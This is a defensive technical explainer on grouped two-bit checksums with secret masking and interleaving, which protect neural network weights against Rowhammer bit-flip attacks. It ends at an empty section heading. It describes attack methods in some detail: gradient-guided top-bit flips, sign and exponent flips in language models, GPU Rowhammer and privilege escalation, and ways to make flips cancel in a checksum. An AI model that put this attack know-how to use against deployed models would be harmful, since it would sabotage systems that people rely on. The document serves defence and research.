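# Grouped checksums over the top bits of neural network weights, with secret grouping

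## Which weight bits attackers flip, and what the check assumes

A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns in training and combines with its inputs to produce an answer. There are usually millions or billions of weights, too many to fit in the processor chip's own memory, so they are kept in main memory (DRAM) while the network runs. An attacker who can change a few bits there can ruin the network without touching its inputs. A grouped checksum is a low-overhead defence against this. The defender sums the weights in small groups, keeps two bits of each sum as a signature, and recomputes the signatures as the weights come back from memory. If a signature has changed, the program sets every weight in that group to zero. Keeping the grouping secret makes it hard for an attacker to choose flips that cancel out in a sum.

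In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) based a check of this kind on the observation that attackers who want the most damage per flip nearly always target the same bit position in a weight.

### The top bit of an 8-bit weight

Training normally produces floating-point weights. To save memory and time, engineers often quantize them, which means rounding each one to an integer that fits in 8 bits. The usual method divides the largest weight in a layer by 127 to get a step size, then stores every weight as a whole number of steps. Rakin, He and Fan also use this method in *Bit-Flip Attack*.

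Computers hold signed integers in a format known as two's complement. Eight bits, from b₇ at the top to b₀ at the bottom, stand for

w = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀

Only the top bit, called the most significant bit (MSB), has a negative place value, so it also serves as the sign bit. For example, the weight −7 is stored as 11111001, because −128 + 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 1 = −7. Flipping the top bit gives 01111001, which is 121, and turns a weak negative connection into one of the strongest positive connections in the layer. Flipping the bottom bit instead changes −7 to −8, which will rarely matter.

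Flipping the MSB moves any weight by 128 steps, slightly more than the layer's largest weight. The weight goes up if the bit was 1 and down if it was 0. Flipping the next bit moves the weight by 64 steps, the one below it by 32, and so on.

### How attackers flip bits, and how they choose them

Attackers usually flip the bits with Rowhammer. DRAM stores each bit as a small electrical charge in cells laid out in rows, and a program that repeatedly accesses some rows can drain charge from neighboring rows until bits there change. The attacker doesn't need permission to write to the victim's data, but must run a program on the same machine and have some luck or skill in getting that data onto weak cells. The problem has grown as memory has become denser. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites earlier measurements in which the number of accesses needed for a first flip fell from 139,000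 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4.

Flipping random bits does little damage to a quantized network. When Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, it lost less than 1% accuracy. Their progressive bit search instead uses the gradient (how steeply the network's error changes with each bit) to find a highly damaging bit, flips it, and searches again from the damaged network. Flipping 13 of ResNet-18's 93 million bits this way cut its accuracy on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 image categories, from 69.8% to 0.1%, which is no better than random guessing. On the smaller ResNet-20, the attack needed between 7 and 17 flips across five trials. The attacker must be able to read the weights and needs a small batch of sample inputs, but not the training set. Later papers call this attack BFA, PBFA or PBS.

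### RADAR's profile of the attack

Li and colleagues ran the search 100 times against each of two 8-bit networks, with ten flips per run, and recorded every bit it selected. The networks were ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet.

| | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| MSB flipped from 1 to 0 | 666 | 897 |
| MSB flipped from 0 to 1 | 334 | 16 |
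| Any other bit | 0 | 87 |
| Target weight between −32 and 32 | 844 of 1,000 | 936 of 979 |
| Accuracy before the attack | 90.15% | 69.79% |
| Accuracy after 5 flips | 40.72% | 5.66% |
| Accuracy after 10 flips | 18.01% | 0.18% |

The search picked the MSB for every flip on ResNet-20 but for only 913 in 1,000 flips on ResNet-18, although Li and colleagues write that it always picks the MSB. About one flip in eleven on ResNet-18 therefore landed on a bit that an MSB check covers less well.

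The preference for MSBs follows from the two's complement formula, so it is not specific to these two networks. The error's gradient with respect to a bit is its gradient with respect to the whole weight, multiplied by the bit's place value. Within any one weight, the MSB's gradient is therefore twice as large in magnitude as the next bit's and 128 times as large as the lowest bit's. However, an MSB flip can only raise a negative weight or lower a non-negative one. If increasing the error requires the opposite change, the search has to flip a lower bit, which may account for some of the 87 exceptions.

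Most of the targets were small weights, and flipping the MSB of a small weight gives it a magnitude of at least 96. Li and colleagues believe this jump is the main cause of the collapse. The figures are weaker evidence that the search favors small weights, since most weights in a trained layer are close to zero and a random choice would also pick mostly small ones. Either way, if the typical target was near zero before the attack, setting it to zero is a decent repair.

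The chosen bits were also scattered across each layer. When Li and colleagues divided the weights into small groups, two chosen bits rarely fell into the same group, though the proportion that did rose faster than linearly with group size. Sharing a group matters because two flips can cancel out in the group's sum, while a single MSB flip always changes it.

### Whether the pattern still holds

The check's assumption that attackers flip the top bits still holds for 8-bit integer weights, as far as anyone has tested. Flipping the top bit still changes such a weight the most, and progressive bit search still works. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* and reduced four quantized image and speech networks to chance accuracy with 6 to 19 flips. But many models now run with floating-point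 weights, and attackers have found targets other than the weights that RADAR covers.

In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv attacked the top bit of floating-point weights, which sets the sign. Their simplest method ranks the weights in the early layers by magnitude and flips the signs of the largest, without any search. Two such flips reduced the score of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning language model, from 78% to 0% on a fixed set of 50 mathematics problems, and the model kept repeating the same sentence. With 27 random sign flips in the same part of the model, it still scored 70%. Fifty problems is a small test, but it is enough to show a drop this large.

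Flipping the sign bit of a floating-point weight can still do severe damage, but an attacker has to target large weights. In 8-bit two's complement, the flip changes every weight by 128 steps. A floating-point number stores its sign separately from its magnitude, so the flip turns w into −w, a change of 2|w|. RADAR's repair is therefore less effective in floating point, because zeroing a large weight after a sign flip only halves the error.

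Flipping an exponent bit in a floating-point weight can do more harm than flipping the sign bit, because the exponent sets the number's scale and one flip can make an ordinary weight enormous. In the language models that Galil and colleagues tested, one well-chosen exponent flip in the first five blocks reduced accuracy to zero, and a single random one left Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking at 6%. In image networks, with ten flips, sign bits did more harm in six of the eleven models compared and exponent bits in the other five. The study is less useful for 8-bit weights because it describes one set of image results as coming from 8-bit models, then lists many of the same figures in an appendix as full-precision results.

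Galil and colleagues also tried protecting only the weights they ranked highest, then ran progressive bit search with up to ten flips. ResNet-18 lost 89% of its accuracy on average without protection, and none with about 1% of its weights out of the attacker's reach. With the same level of protection, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer lost about 1% or less. They write that this protection nullifies the attack on every model, but in their own results MobileNet-V2, a compact network for phones, still lost 44%. The choice of weights matters a great deal, since shielding a random 20% of the sign bits made little difference in a separate stress test with 100,000 random sign flips.

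RADAR was designed with ordinary processor memory in mind, but most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs) with their own memory. GPUHammer (Lin et al., August 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer flips on a discrete GPU. It found eight on an NVIDIA A6000 and none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080. A single flip in the top exponent bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight was enough to reduce ResNet-50's accuracy from 80% to 0.08%, while flips in lower bits had almost no effect. The top exponent bit sits just below the sign bit, so a check that covers only the sign bit would miss this flip.

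The A6000 experiments ran with error-correcting memory (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra bits that let the hardware repair any single flip in a short stretch of data. NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence, but it is no longer sufficient. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte across four NVIDIA GPU models, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the first attack. At that density, some flips fall so close together that ECC cannot correct them. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which crashed the GPU, and occasional triple flips corrupted data without being detected. These results strengthen the case for checking the weights themselves.

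The most awkward result for RADAR concerns attackers who know nothing about the weights' values. An 8-bit quantized network usually keeps its biases (constants added to each layer's output) in 32-bit form, and language models also keep their normalization weights, which rescale signals between layers, at high precision. Abumandour and colleagues flipped single random bits in both the high-precision tensors and the 8-bit weights. In ResNet-18, a flip in a high-precision tensor lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a flip in the 8-bit weights did not lower it. Their attack, CoarseHammer, needs the network's architecture but no weights, gradients or data, and can use a flip anywhere in the small high-precision tensors. In tests that assumed every chosen bit flips, it reduced ten models to random guessing in 81.5% to 100% of runs, and the median successful run took at most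 24 flips. With real Rowhammer flips on an Intel server, it brought all ten models to within about two percentage points of random guessing.

Abumandour and colleagues name RADAR among the defences that guard bits their attack, CoarseHammer, does not need. They did not run the attack against RADAR, but its checksum covers only 8-bit weights, so it cannot detect a change in a 32-bit bias. The gap looks fixable because the unchecked tensors are small. In the six image and speech networks, the 8-bit tensors hold between 90.3% and 99.8% of all parameter bits. A check built today should also cover the other tensors, with a signature suited to their format.

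### What the attacker can and cannot do

RADAR assumes an attacker who can flip bits in main memory while the network is running, knows the architecture and every weight, and has a small dataset resembling the training data. A knowledgeable attacker also knows that a checksum protects the weights, but does not know the masking key or the interleaving. The masking key is a string of secret bits that decide whether each weight is added to or subtracted from its group's sum. The interleaving is the rule that forms each group from weights far apart in memory.

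The check assumes that the attacker cannot access on-chip memory or the system kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. On-chip memory holds the secrets and the golden signatures, the reference copies that the defender computes from the clean model. Li and colleagues justify excluding the kernel on the ground that an attacker who could corrupt it could break the whole system anyway. They also expect the attacker to stop once accuracy has dropped badly, because every flip takes time and effort. Since the golden signatures describe the model as it was when the defender computed them, the check cannot detect earlier corruption of the weights.

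The kernel assumption was reasonable in 2021 but is less so now. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) started from an ordinary GPU program with no special rights and used Rowhammer to corrupt the tables that map GPU memory. This gave the program read and write access to all GPU memory, which led to full administrator control of the host computer. ECC was off in those experiments, but Lin and colleagues showed in their GPUThor work that privilege escalation is possible with ECC on. An attacker can therefore use the same kind of fault that RADAR guards against to break its kernel assumption.

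An attacker with this access can undermine a careless installation even without reaching the kernel. In the GPUBreach experiments, Lin and colleagues read another program's cryptographic keys out of GPU memory, and a masking key stored there could be read the same way. They also changed a single branch in NVIDIA's linear-algebra code, which cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. This left the weights intact, so every signature would have matched.

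On-chip memory is safer, but not perfectly safe. Abumandour and colleagues cite earlier work that disturbed it with a laser, or from a neighbouring user's circuit on a shared reprogrammable chip. For most deployments, the more practical concern is who else can run code on the machine. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU mode gives each user separate memory channels, and Lin and colleagues expected that separation to block the cross-user tampering in their GPUHammer attack.

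## Computing a two-bit signature for a group of weights

RADAR's signature is easy to compute by hand, and the arithmetic is enough to predict most of what the check will catch or miss.

### The algorithm

Li and colleagues compute signatures one layer at a time. The program interleaves the layer's weights, then cuts the reordered list into groups of G, padding the last one if the layer does not divide evenly. For each group, it does the following:

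1. Take the next bit of the layer's masking key for each weight. If the bit is 1, add the weight to a running total. If it is 0, subtract the weight.
2. Call the final total M, and keep two bits of it: S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2.
3. Compare these two bits with the group's golden signature, and raise an alarm if either differs.

The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, and "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by 2. Computing the golden signatures takes only the first two steps.

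No division is necessary, because S_B is simply bit 7 of M and S_A is bit 8, counting the lowest bit as bit 0. In Python:

```
def signature(weights, mask):
    M = 0
    for w, bit in zip(weights, mask):
        M += int(w) if bit else -int(w)
    return (M >> 7) & 3        # equals 2*S_A + S_B
```

Two mistakes are easy to make in other languages. The first is to use integer division in C, which rounds toward zero, so −99/128 gives 0 instead of −1 and the program misses flips it should catch. An arithmetic right shift avoids this. The second is to do the sum in 8 bits, which loses S_A. Overflow in a 16-bit total is harmless because the signature depends only on the lowest nine bits of M. Widening each weight before negating it is also safest, because flipping the top bit of a zero weight gives −128, and a signed 8-bit integer cannot hold +128.

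### A group of four weights

For example, a group with weights 12, −7, 30 and −20 and mask +, −, +, + has a masked sum of 12 + 7 + 30 − 20 = 29, which gives the signature 00. The table shows what happens to this group under attack, with the unmasked sum for comparison. S_A comes first in each signature.

| State of the group | M with mask | Signature | M without mask | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
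| Clean | 29 | 00 | 15 | 00 |
| −7 becomes 121 | −99 | 11 | 143 | 01 |
| −7 becomes 121, −20 becomes 108 | 29 | 00 | 271 | 10 |
| 12 becomes −116, −7 becomes 121 | −227 | 10 | 15 | 00 |

Each change in the table is an MSB flip. The check detects the single flip with or without the mask. The two flips in the third row each increase a weight by 128. The mask subtracts one weight and adds the other, so the changes cancel and the check misses a pair that the plain sum would have detected. In the last row, the two weights change in opposite directions, and only the masked sum detects the pair.

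### Why an odd number of MSB flips always shows

The two signature bits hold the number ⌊M/128⌋ mod 4, a counter that runs from 0 to 3 and wraps around. An MSB flip changes M by exactly 128, so it moves the counter one step up or down and does not change the lowest seven bits of M. The check can therefore discard those seven bits.

The counter can return to its starting value only after an even number of single steps. One step up and one step down cancel, and four steps in the same direction take the counter all the way round. A plain sum therefore misses two MSB flips in opposite directions, as well as four in the same direction.

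S_B alone would be a parity bit, which misses any even number of MSB flips. Ordinary checksums have the same weakness. Plummer (1978), in *TCP Checksum Function Design*, pointed out that a two's complement sum stays the same when an even number of ones is lost from the top bit position. Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015), in *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, trace the problem to the carry out of the top bit, which such a sum usually discards. S_A keeps that carry, so the check can detect two flips that change the sum in the same direction.

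According to Koopman and colleagues, an idealized k-bit hash that mixes its input perfectly misses an error with probability 1/2ᵏ, or 25% for two bits. RADAR's signature does better than this on the most common case, a lone MSB flip, which it never misses. With random masking, it does worse than the ideal hash on pairs of MSB flips.

### What the mask gains and what it costs

If every weight in a group has its own random mask bit, each MSB flip is equally likely to move the counter up or down, whichever way the weight itself moved. If n flips land in the group and k of them lower M, the counter moves by n − 2k steps. For an even n, the signature stays the same only when n − 2k is a multiple of 4, which means that k and n/2 are both even or both odd. Since k behaves like the number of heads in n fair coin tosses, it is equally likely to be even or odd. Any positive even number of MSB flips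 therefore goes undetected with probability 1/2.

Masking raises the chance of detecting a pair of opposite flips from zero to one half, but lowers the chance for a pair in the same direction from certainty to one half. Whether it improves detection overall depends on which flips the attacker makes. In Li and colleagues' profile of ResNet-18, nearly all the MSB flips went from 1 to 0, so two picked at random would have the same direction about 97% of the time. If pairs that share a group are similar, a plain sum would catch nearly all of them, and a masked sum would catch half. On ResNet-20 the directions were more mixed and the figure is about 56%, so masking would lower detection only slightly.

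The mask is a small net loss against an attacker who ignores the check. The loss is small because two flips rarely share a group. The mask is meant to defend against an attacker who knows about the check and could otherwise evade it every time by putting two opposed flips in the same group. With the mask, each such pair has an even chance of escaping, so five independent pairs all escape only one time in 32. The mask also hides M, which makes it harder to predict what flips in lower bits would leave the signature unchanged. Li and colleagues report results with and without interleaving but not with and without the mask, so their experiments do not measure how large either effect is in practice.

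A defender who can store a third bit could reduce the loss. One option is to compute a second sum under an independent mask and store its S_A, which lowers the escape probability for an even number of MSB flips from 1/2 to 1/4. Another is to store S_A from the plain sum alongside the masked signature, which catches every pair of flips in the same direction and still catches half of the pairs in opposite directions. Both options require a second addition for every weight, but not a second S_B, because the parity of the MSB flips is the same under any mask.

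### How long the masking key needs to be

The one-half figure depends on independent mask bits, and RADAR's key may be too short to provide them. Li and colleagues give each layer a 16-bit key and consider its 2¹⁶ combinations sufficient. Their algorithm requires a new key bit for every weight, but they use groups of up to 1,024 weights and do not explain how a 16-bit key supplies enough bits.

The key presumably repeats. If so, weights 16 places apart in a group always share a mask bit, and two opposed flips in such a pair cancel just as they would in a plain sum. In a group of 512, each key bit would control 32 weights, and about 6% of all pairs would share one. Reversing every bit of the key only changes the sign of M, which doesn't affect whether a set of MSB flips cancels, so the 65,536 keys give at most 32,768 different patterns of cancellation.

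A longer keystream removes the pairs whose mask bits always match and makes the whole mask much harder to guess, though the odds on any single blind pair stay at one half. The defender keeps one short secret seed on the chip and uses a cipher to expand it into as many mask bits as there are weights, with a different stream for each layer. The program has to regenerate the same stream each time it checks the weights, so this adds computation rather than storage.

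### Flips below the top bit

A flip in the next bit down, often written MSB−1, moves M by 64. The signature changes only if M crosses a multiple of 128. In the four-weight group, where M is 29, a flip that raises M to 93 leaves the signature at 00, and one that lowers M to −35 changes it to 11. If M is equally likely to lie anywhere between two multiples of 128, the check catches a flip that moves M by 64 half the time, one that moves it by 32 a quarter of the time, and one in the lowest bit once in 128 times. These rates are approximate, particularly for small groups, where M tends to stay close to zero.

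This is roughly consistent with RADAR's results on ResNet-18, where 87 of every 1,000 flips in the attack profile were outside the MSB. Ignoring pairs, if all 87 were in MSB−1 and the check caught half of them, it would catch about 95.7% of all flips, close to the 96.1% that Li and colleagues measured.

The defender can cover MSB−1 properly by keeping a third bit, S_C = ⌊M/64⌋ mod 2. Together, the three bits hold ⌊M/64⌋ mod 8. An MSB−1 flip moves this three-bit counter by one step and an MSB flip moves it by two, so an odd number of MSB−1 flips always changes S_C, regardless of any MSB flips. The next table gives the chance of an alarm for flips in one group.

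| Flips in one group | Two bits, no mask | Two bits, random mask | Three bits, random mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MSB | Always | Always | Always |
| Two MSBs, same direction | Always | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two MSBs, opposite directions | Never | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Four MSBs, same direction | Never | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One MSB−1 | About 1/2 | About 1/2 | Always |
| Two MSB−1, same direction | Always | 1/2 | 1/2 |
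| Two MSB−1, opposite directions | Never | 1/2 | 1/2 |

S_C, the third signature bit, does not help detect pairs of MSB flips. Li and colleagues first argue that it is inefficient, because an attacker restricted to MSB−1 needs around 30 flips on ResNet-20 to do the damage of 10 MSB flips. They later adopt it against knowledgeable attackers and write that it detects attacks on MSB−1 successfully, but they give no detection rate. It increases the size of every signature from two bits to three. The extra storage seems reasonable when attackers know about the check, since a two-bit signature gives them an obvious reason to target MSB−1.

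### Integers of other sizes

The same method works for integers of any width. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) note in *SANAI* that flipping bit j of a b-bit two's complement weight changes its value by 2ʲ, and flipping the sign bit changes it by half the range. The signature becomes S_B = ⌊M/2ᵇ⁻¹⌋ mod 2 and S_A = ⌊M/2ᵇ⌋ mod 2. For 4-bit weights, the divisors are 8 and 16. Unsigned weights need no special treatment, because flipping their top bit changes the sum by the same amount.

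Programs often pack two 4-bit weights into each byte, and a check that sums whole bytes will protect only the weight in the upper half. The top bit of the other weight is bit 3 of the byte, so flipping it changes the sum by 8, and the two-bit signature detects that change only about one time in 16. The program has to unpack the weights before summing them.

The 32-bit biases in an 8-bit network need a different choice of bits. A bias usually uses only a small part of its 32-bit range, so flipping a bit well below the top one can still make it enormous. Two bits from the top of the sum would miss many of these flips. Since there are few biases, storing a full 32-bit checksum for each small block takes little storage.

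### Floating-point weights

Floating-point formats change which bit is the most dangerous. A 16-bit FP16 number has one sign bit at the top, then five exponent bits, then ten fraction bits. Ignoring special cases, its value is

w = (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × 1.f

where s is the sign bit, e is the exponent as an unsigned integer and f is the fraction. The top exponent bit is worth 16 in e, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277. BF16, another 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits and a much wider range. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, give the example of 0.5 turning into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The analysis in *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for floating point in general: fraction errors stay bounded, while the worst-case squared error grows doubly exponentially with the number of exponent bits.

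Experiments have also found that flips in exponent bits do the most damage. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) flipped bits in the FP16 calculations of three language models. For the Phi model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell to 62.79% when the flip hit the top exponent bit and stayed above 80% for every other position. The same study found that quantized integer formats recover best from flips, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. Ko and colleagues found that exponent flips could ruin Llama-3.2-1B in BF16 at error rates about ten million times lower than those at which sign or fraction flips began to matter. Both results are better evidence about accidental faults than about attacks on stored weights, because the BoolQ flips hit intermediate results, and so did nearly all of those in Llama, which had about 156 billion intermediate values and only 1 billion weights.

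#### A range test for the top exponent bit

In FP16, the top exponent bit is 1 only when e is at least 16, which means that the weight is at least 2 in magnitude. The threshold is also 2 in BF16 and FP32. If every weight in the clean model is smaller than 2 in magnitude, this bit should always be 0, so if it is 1 in any weight, it has been flipped.

Checking a bit that should always be 0 is much simpler than using a grouped checksum. The check needs no key or golden signature, flips cannot cancel out, and it identifies the individual weight that changed. The program can then clear the bit to recover the exact weight, provided no other bit in it has changed. It can also clear the bit on every load without checking for an attack.

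In *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024) found only two weights outside the range from −2 to 2 across four image networks: AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. They suggest either clamping such weights or keeping a short list of exceptions, which is lossless. They report that clamping reduced AlexNet's accuracy from 57.55% to 56.50%, but their results table gives the original accuracy as 56.55%, so the actual drop may be only 0.05 percentage points.

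Four image classifiers are weak evidence about language models, whose normalization weights can be larger than 2. A defender should count the exceptions in the actual model, which takes one pass over the weights. The test is less suitable for 8-bit floating point because engineers usually scale weights to fill the format's range, so many will exceed 2.

It is better to test the top exponent bit directly than to compare the weight with 2. Flipping that bit in an FP16 weight between 1 and 2 in magnitude produces infinity or NaN ("not a number"), and comparisons of NaN with 2 are always false. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, had a similar problem with a checksum for matrix multiplication. The analysis code did not count non-finite results as alarms, which understated detection of high exponent flips by up to 14 percentage points.

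Even a corrupted weight must be smaller than 2 in magnitude to pass the range test. That rules out the worst outcomes, but 2 is still very large in a layer where most weights are around 0.02. A separate limit for each layer, set at its largest clean weight, is tighter but requires storing one number per layer, which the defender has to keep on the chip with the other reference data.

#### Parity for the remaining bits

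A range test cannot catch a sign flip, because the flip doesn't change the magnitude. Galil and colleagues showed that a couple of well-chosen sign flips can disable a language model, so a floating-point check should also cover the sign bit.

The general method, exclusive-or (XOR) parity, works with any number format and any choice of bit positions. For each protected position, the program XORs that bit across all the weights in the group and stores the result, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd. This detects any odd number of flips in a position but misses any even number.

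Parity is weaker against an attacker than against random errors. Koopman and colleagues calculate that an 8-bit XOR checksum over 1,024 bits misses 12.4% of random double flips, compared with about 7% for an ordinary 8-bit sum. If an attacker always targets the same bit position, every pair of flips falls in the same column, and XOR misses all the pairs that share a group. Masking cannot help, because adding 1 and subtracting 1 have the same effect on parity, so the grouping has to be secret instead.

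Rahaman and colleagues do this with a keyed permutation in SANAI, which protects only the top few bits of the most sensitive layers. They also XOR the parity bits with a keystream generated from a secret seed. The keystream hides the parity bits, which SANAI stores in the weights where an attacker could read them, but it does not change which bit flips cancel out.

For bits at the top of the word, a sum is still better than XOR. The program can treat each FP16 weight's 16 stored bits as a signed integer and compute a three-bit signature with divisors of 65,536, 32,768 and 16,384. A sign flip then acts like an MSB flip, and a top exponent flip acts like an MSB−1 flip. With a random mask, S_A detects half of the cases with an even number of flips.

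Integer sums work better than sums of the floating-point values because they are exact and need no tolerance. In a floating-point sum, rounding can hide small changes, and the result may depend on the order of the additions, so a program that sums the same weights in a different order needs a tolerance to avoid false alarms. That tolerance can let real errors through. In Khosla's experiments, with a threshold chosen to give one false alarm per million BF16 matrix multiplications, the check caught 76% of single exponent flips and none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest fraction bits. Those flips were in the outputs of multiplications, not in stored weights, but the rounding problem is the same.

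A lower exponent bit can be more worth protecting with parity than a higher one. An FP32 weight of 0.05 has the exponent bits 01111010. The four bits after the leading 0 are all 1, and flipping any of them shrinks the weight almost to zero. Flipping the next bit, which is 0, multiplies the weight by 16. *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (2020) found this pattern in ResNet-18, where flips from 0 to 1 sharply reduced accuracy and flips from 1 to 0 barely changed it. Its search method for selecting the bits most worth protecting chose some lower exponent bits over higher ones.

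The recovery step makes this choice more important, because the program sets the whole group to zero after an alarm. A flip that shrinks one weight to almost nothing does about as much harm as setting that weight to zero, so zeroing the group is usually worse than leaving the flip alone. In a model with ordinary weights below 2, it is sensible to start with the range test for the top exponent bit, parity or a signed sum for the sign, and parity for the lower exponent bits that are often 0. The scale factors that convert 8-bit weights back to real values are also floating-point numbers, and they need the same protection because a single exponent flip rescales a whole channel or layer.

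## Assigning weights to groups with a secret key

A single MSB flip in a group always changes the signature, but two flips in the same group can cancel. How often two flips share a group depends on how the defender assigns weights to groups. The simplest method, cutting each layer into runs of G neighboring weights, is a poor choice.

### Why neighboring weights should not share a group

Anyone who knows the group size can work out which weights are grouped together. An attacker can then pair an upward flip with a downward one in the same group. Even with a random mask, half of these pairs go undetected.

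Damaging flips also tend to cluster. *Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators* (2020) used the "spatial locality" of the flips to detect attacks. *SBFA* (2025), which searched for single flips that ruin a language model, found a large share of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's critical bits in one weight matrix near the input. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the most damaging bits of robot-control models in an early language layer in one design and in the last layer of the action-generating part in another.

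Two flips in the same layer can fall in different groups, especially in a matrix with tens of millions of weights. But these results mean that a defender should plan for all of an attacker's flips being in one layer.

Bit flips also seem to cluster within layers. Rahaman and colleagues used progressive bit search to flip 500 bits in a ResNet-18 and counted the flips in each run of 24 neighboring weights. The run with the most flips was in the first layer and had 27, and nearly every weight in it had one of its top two bits flipped.

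RADAR's results on ResNet-20 are consistent with this. With groups of 64 neighboring weights, Li and colleagues detected only about seven of ten flips. All the flips in their ResNet-20 profile were in MSBs, so the missed flips must have shared groups. If the ten flips had landed at random among the network's roughly 270,000 weights, each would have had about a 1 in 500 chance of sharing a group with another.

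### RADAR's interleaving

Interleaving forms each group from weights that are far apart in memory. Communication engineers use the same technique to spread a burst of errors over many blocks of data. In RADAR's example, each group has 16 weights spaced 8 apart. Group 0 contains weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120. Group 1 starts at weight 1 and ends at 121, and the pattern continues through group 7, which ends at weight 127.

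The paper's notation does not match this example. Li and colleagues describe N groups of weights that are N_W places apart, then set N = 16 and N_W = 8. The example actually has eight groups of 16, so N is the group size and N_W is the number of groups as well as the distance. A consistent version, for a layer padded to n weights, where n is a multiple of G, is

D = n/G

group k = {k, k + D, k + 2D, …, k + (G − 1)D}, for k = 0, 1, …, D − 1

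Here D is both the number of groups and the distance between weights in a group. The example has n = 128, G = 16 and D = 8.

In their experiments, Li and colleagues set the distance to G instead, which can put neighboring weights in the same group when a layer is small. ResNet-18 has layers of 36,864 weights, and with a distance of 512, each sequence of evenly spaced weights has only 72 members. A group of 512 therefore needs more than seven sequences. If the program takes the sequences in order, as the pseudocode suggests, weights 0 to 6 end up in the same group. A distance of D always separates neighbors, but a distance of G does so reliably only when the layer has at least G² weights, which is 262,144 for groups of 512.

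Li and colleagues also add an offset of 3 but don't say where they apply it. Shifting every position by 3 would leave the same weights grouped together. A more useful version treats the layer as G rows of D weights and shifts each row three places further than the one before. In the 128-weight example, group 0 would then start with weights 0, 11, 22 and 25.

The shift matters because the layer has a regular structure. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) injected random flips into OPT-125M, a small language model, and traced the catastrophic failures it examined to weights that multiply a single input channel. That channel's signal reached about 6, while its neighbors mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero. The affected layer has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. Software usually stores all the weights for one output together, then all the weights for the next, so the weights for any one input are 768 places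 apart.

With groups of 512, D is 4,608, which is six times 768, so every weight in a group multiplies the same input, and the 3,072 weights of the dangerous channel fill six groups. Two flips among those weights would have about a one in six chance of sharing a group, compared with about one in 4,600 if the grouping were random. Shifting each row by three more places reduces the chance to about one in 3,100.

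### How many groupings the attacker has to consider

Li and colleagues suggest keeping the distance secret in on-chip memory and using a different one for each layer. This is better than a public grouping, but the choice of distances is small. In a layer of 36,864 weights with groups of 512, the distance must be between 2 and 72 to guarantee that neighbors are kept apart, which leaves 71 possibilities, or about six bits of secrecy. Allowing every distance up to the length of the layer would give only about 15 bits. If the defender always uses D or G as the distance, an attacker who knows the group size also knows the distance.

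Using a different distance in each layer doesn't help much against an attacker who needs to attack only one layer. The attacker also doesn't need to guess the distance exactly, because two weights can share a group under several different distances.

A keyed permutation is much harder to guess. It uses a secret key to shuffle the weight positions, then cuts the shuffled list into groups. If π(i) is the new position of weight i, that weight belongs to group ⌊π(i)/G⌋. The number of ways to divide n weights into groups of G is

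n! / [(G!)ⁿᐟᴳ × (n/G)!]

A layer of 36,864 weights can be divided into groups of 512 in about 2 to the power 226,700 ways. A 128-bit key can select at most 2¹²⁸ of these groupings, but that is still far too many for an attacker to guess the key. An attacker who can't read the key therefore has to choose which bits to flip without knowing which weights are grouped together.

### The chance that two flips share a group

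Under a uniformly random permutation, take any weight in a layer of n. Its group has G − 1 other places, and each of the other n − 1 weights is equally likely to fill any of them. The chance that two given weights share a group is therefore

(G − 1)/(n − 1)

There are F(F − 1)/2 pairs among F flipped weights, so the expected number of pairs that share a group is

F(F − 1)/2 × (G − 1)/(n − 1)

With n = 36,864, G = 512 and F = 10, the expected number of pairs that share a group is 45 × 511/36,863, or about 0.62. There is a 48% chance that at least one pair shares a group. The next table gives the expected number of shared pairs when all ten flips hit one layer.

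| Layer | Weights | G = 64 | G = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 64 channels | 36,864 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-18, 256 channels | 589,824 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-18, 512 channels | 2,359,296 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, down-projection | 58,720,256 | 0.00005 | 0.0004 |

Shared groups are mainly a problem in small layers, where using smaller groups adds few checksums because there are few weights. In the large matrices of a language model, ten blind flips will almost never share a group. If the flips hit several layers, the defender can apply the formula to each layer and add the results.

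The same formula describes random flips under any fixed grouping, including runs of neighboring weights. With a secret permutation, the formula also holds for flips that an attacker chooses carefully, as long as the choice does not depend on the key. Clustering the flips makes no difference, because two adjacent weights are no more likely to share a group than two at opposite ends of the layer.

### Testing keyed grouping against neighboring groups

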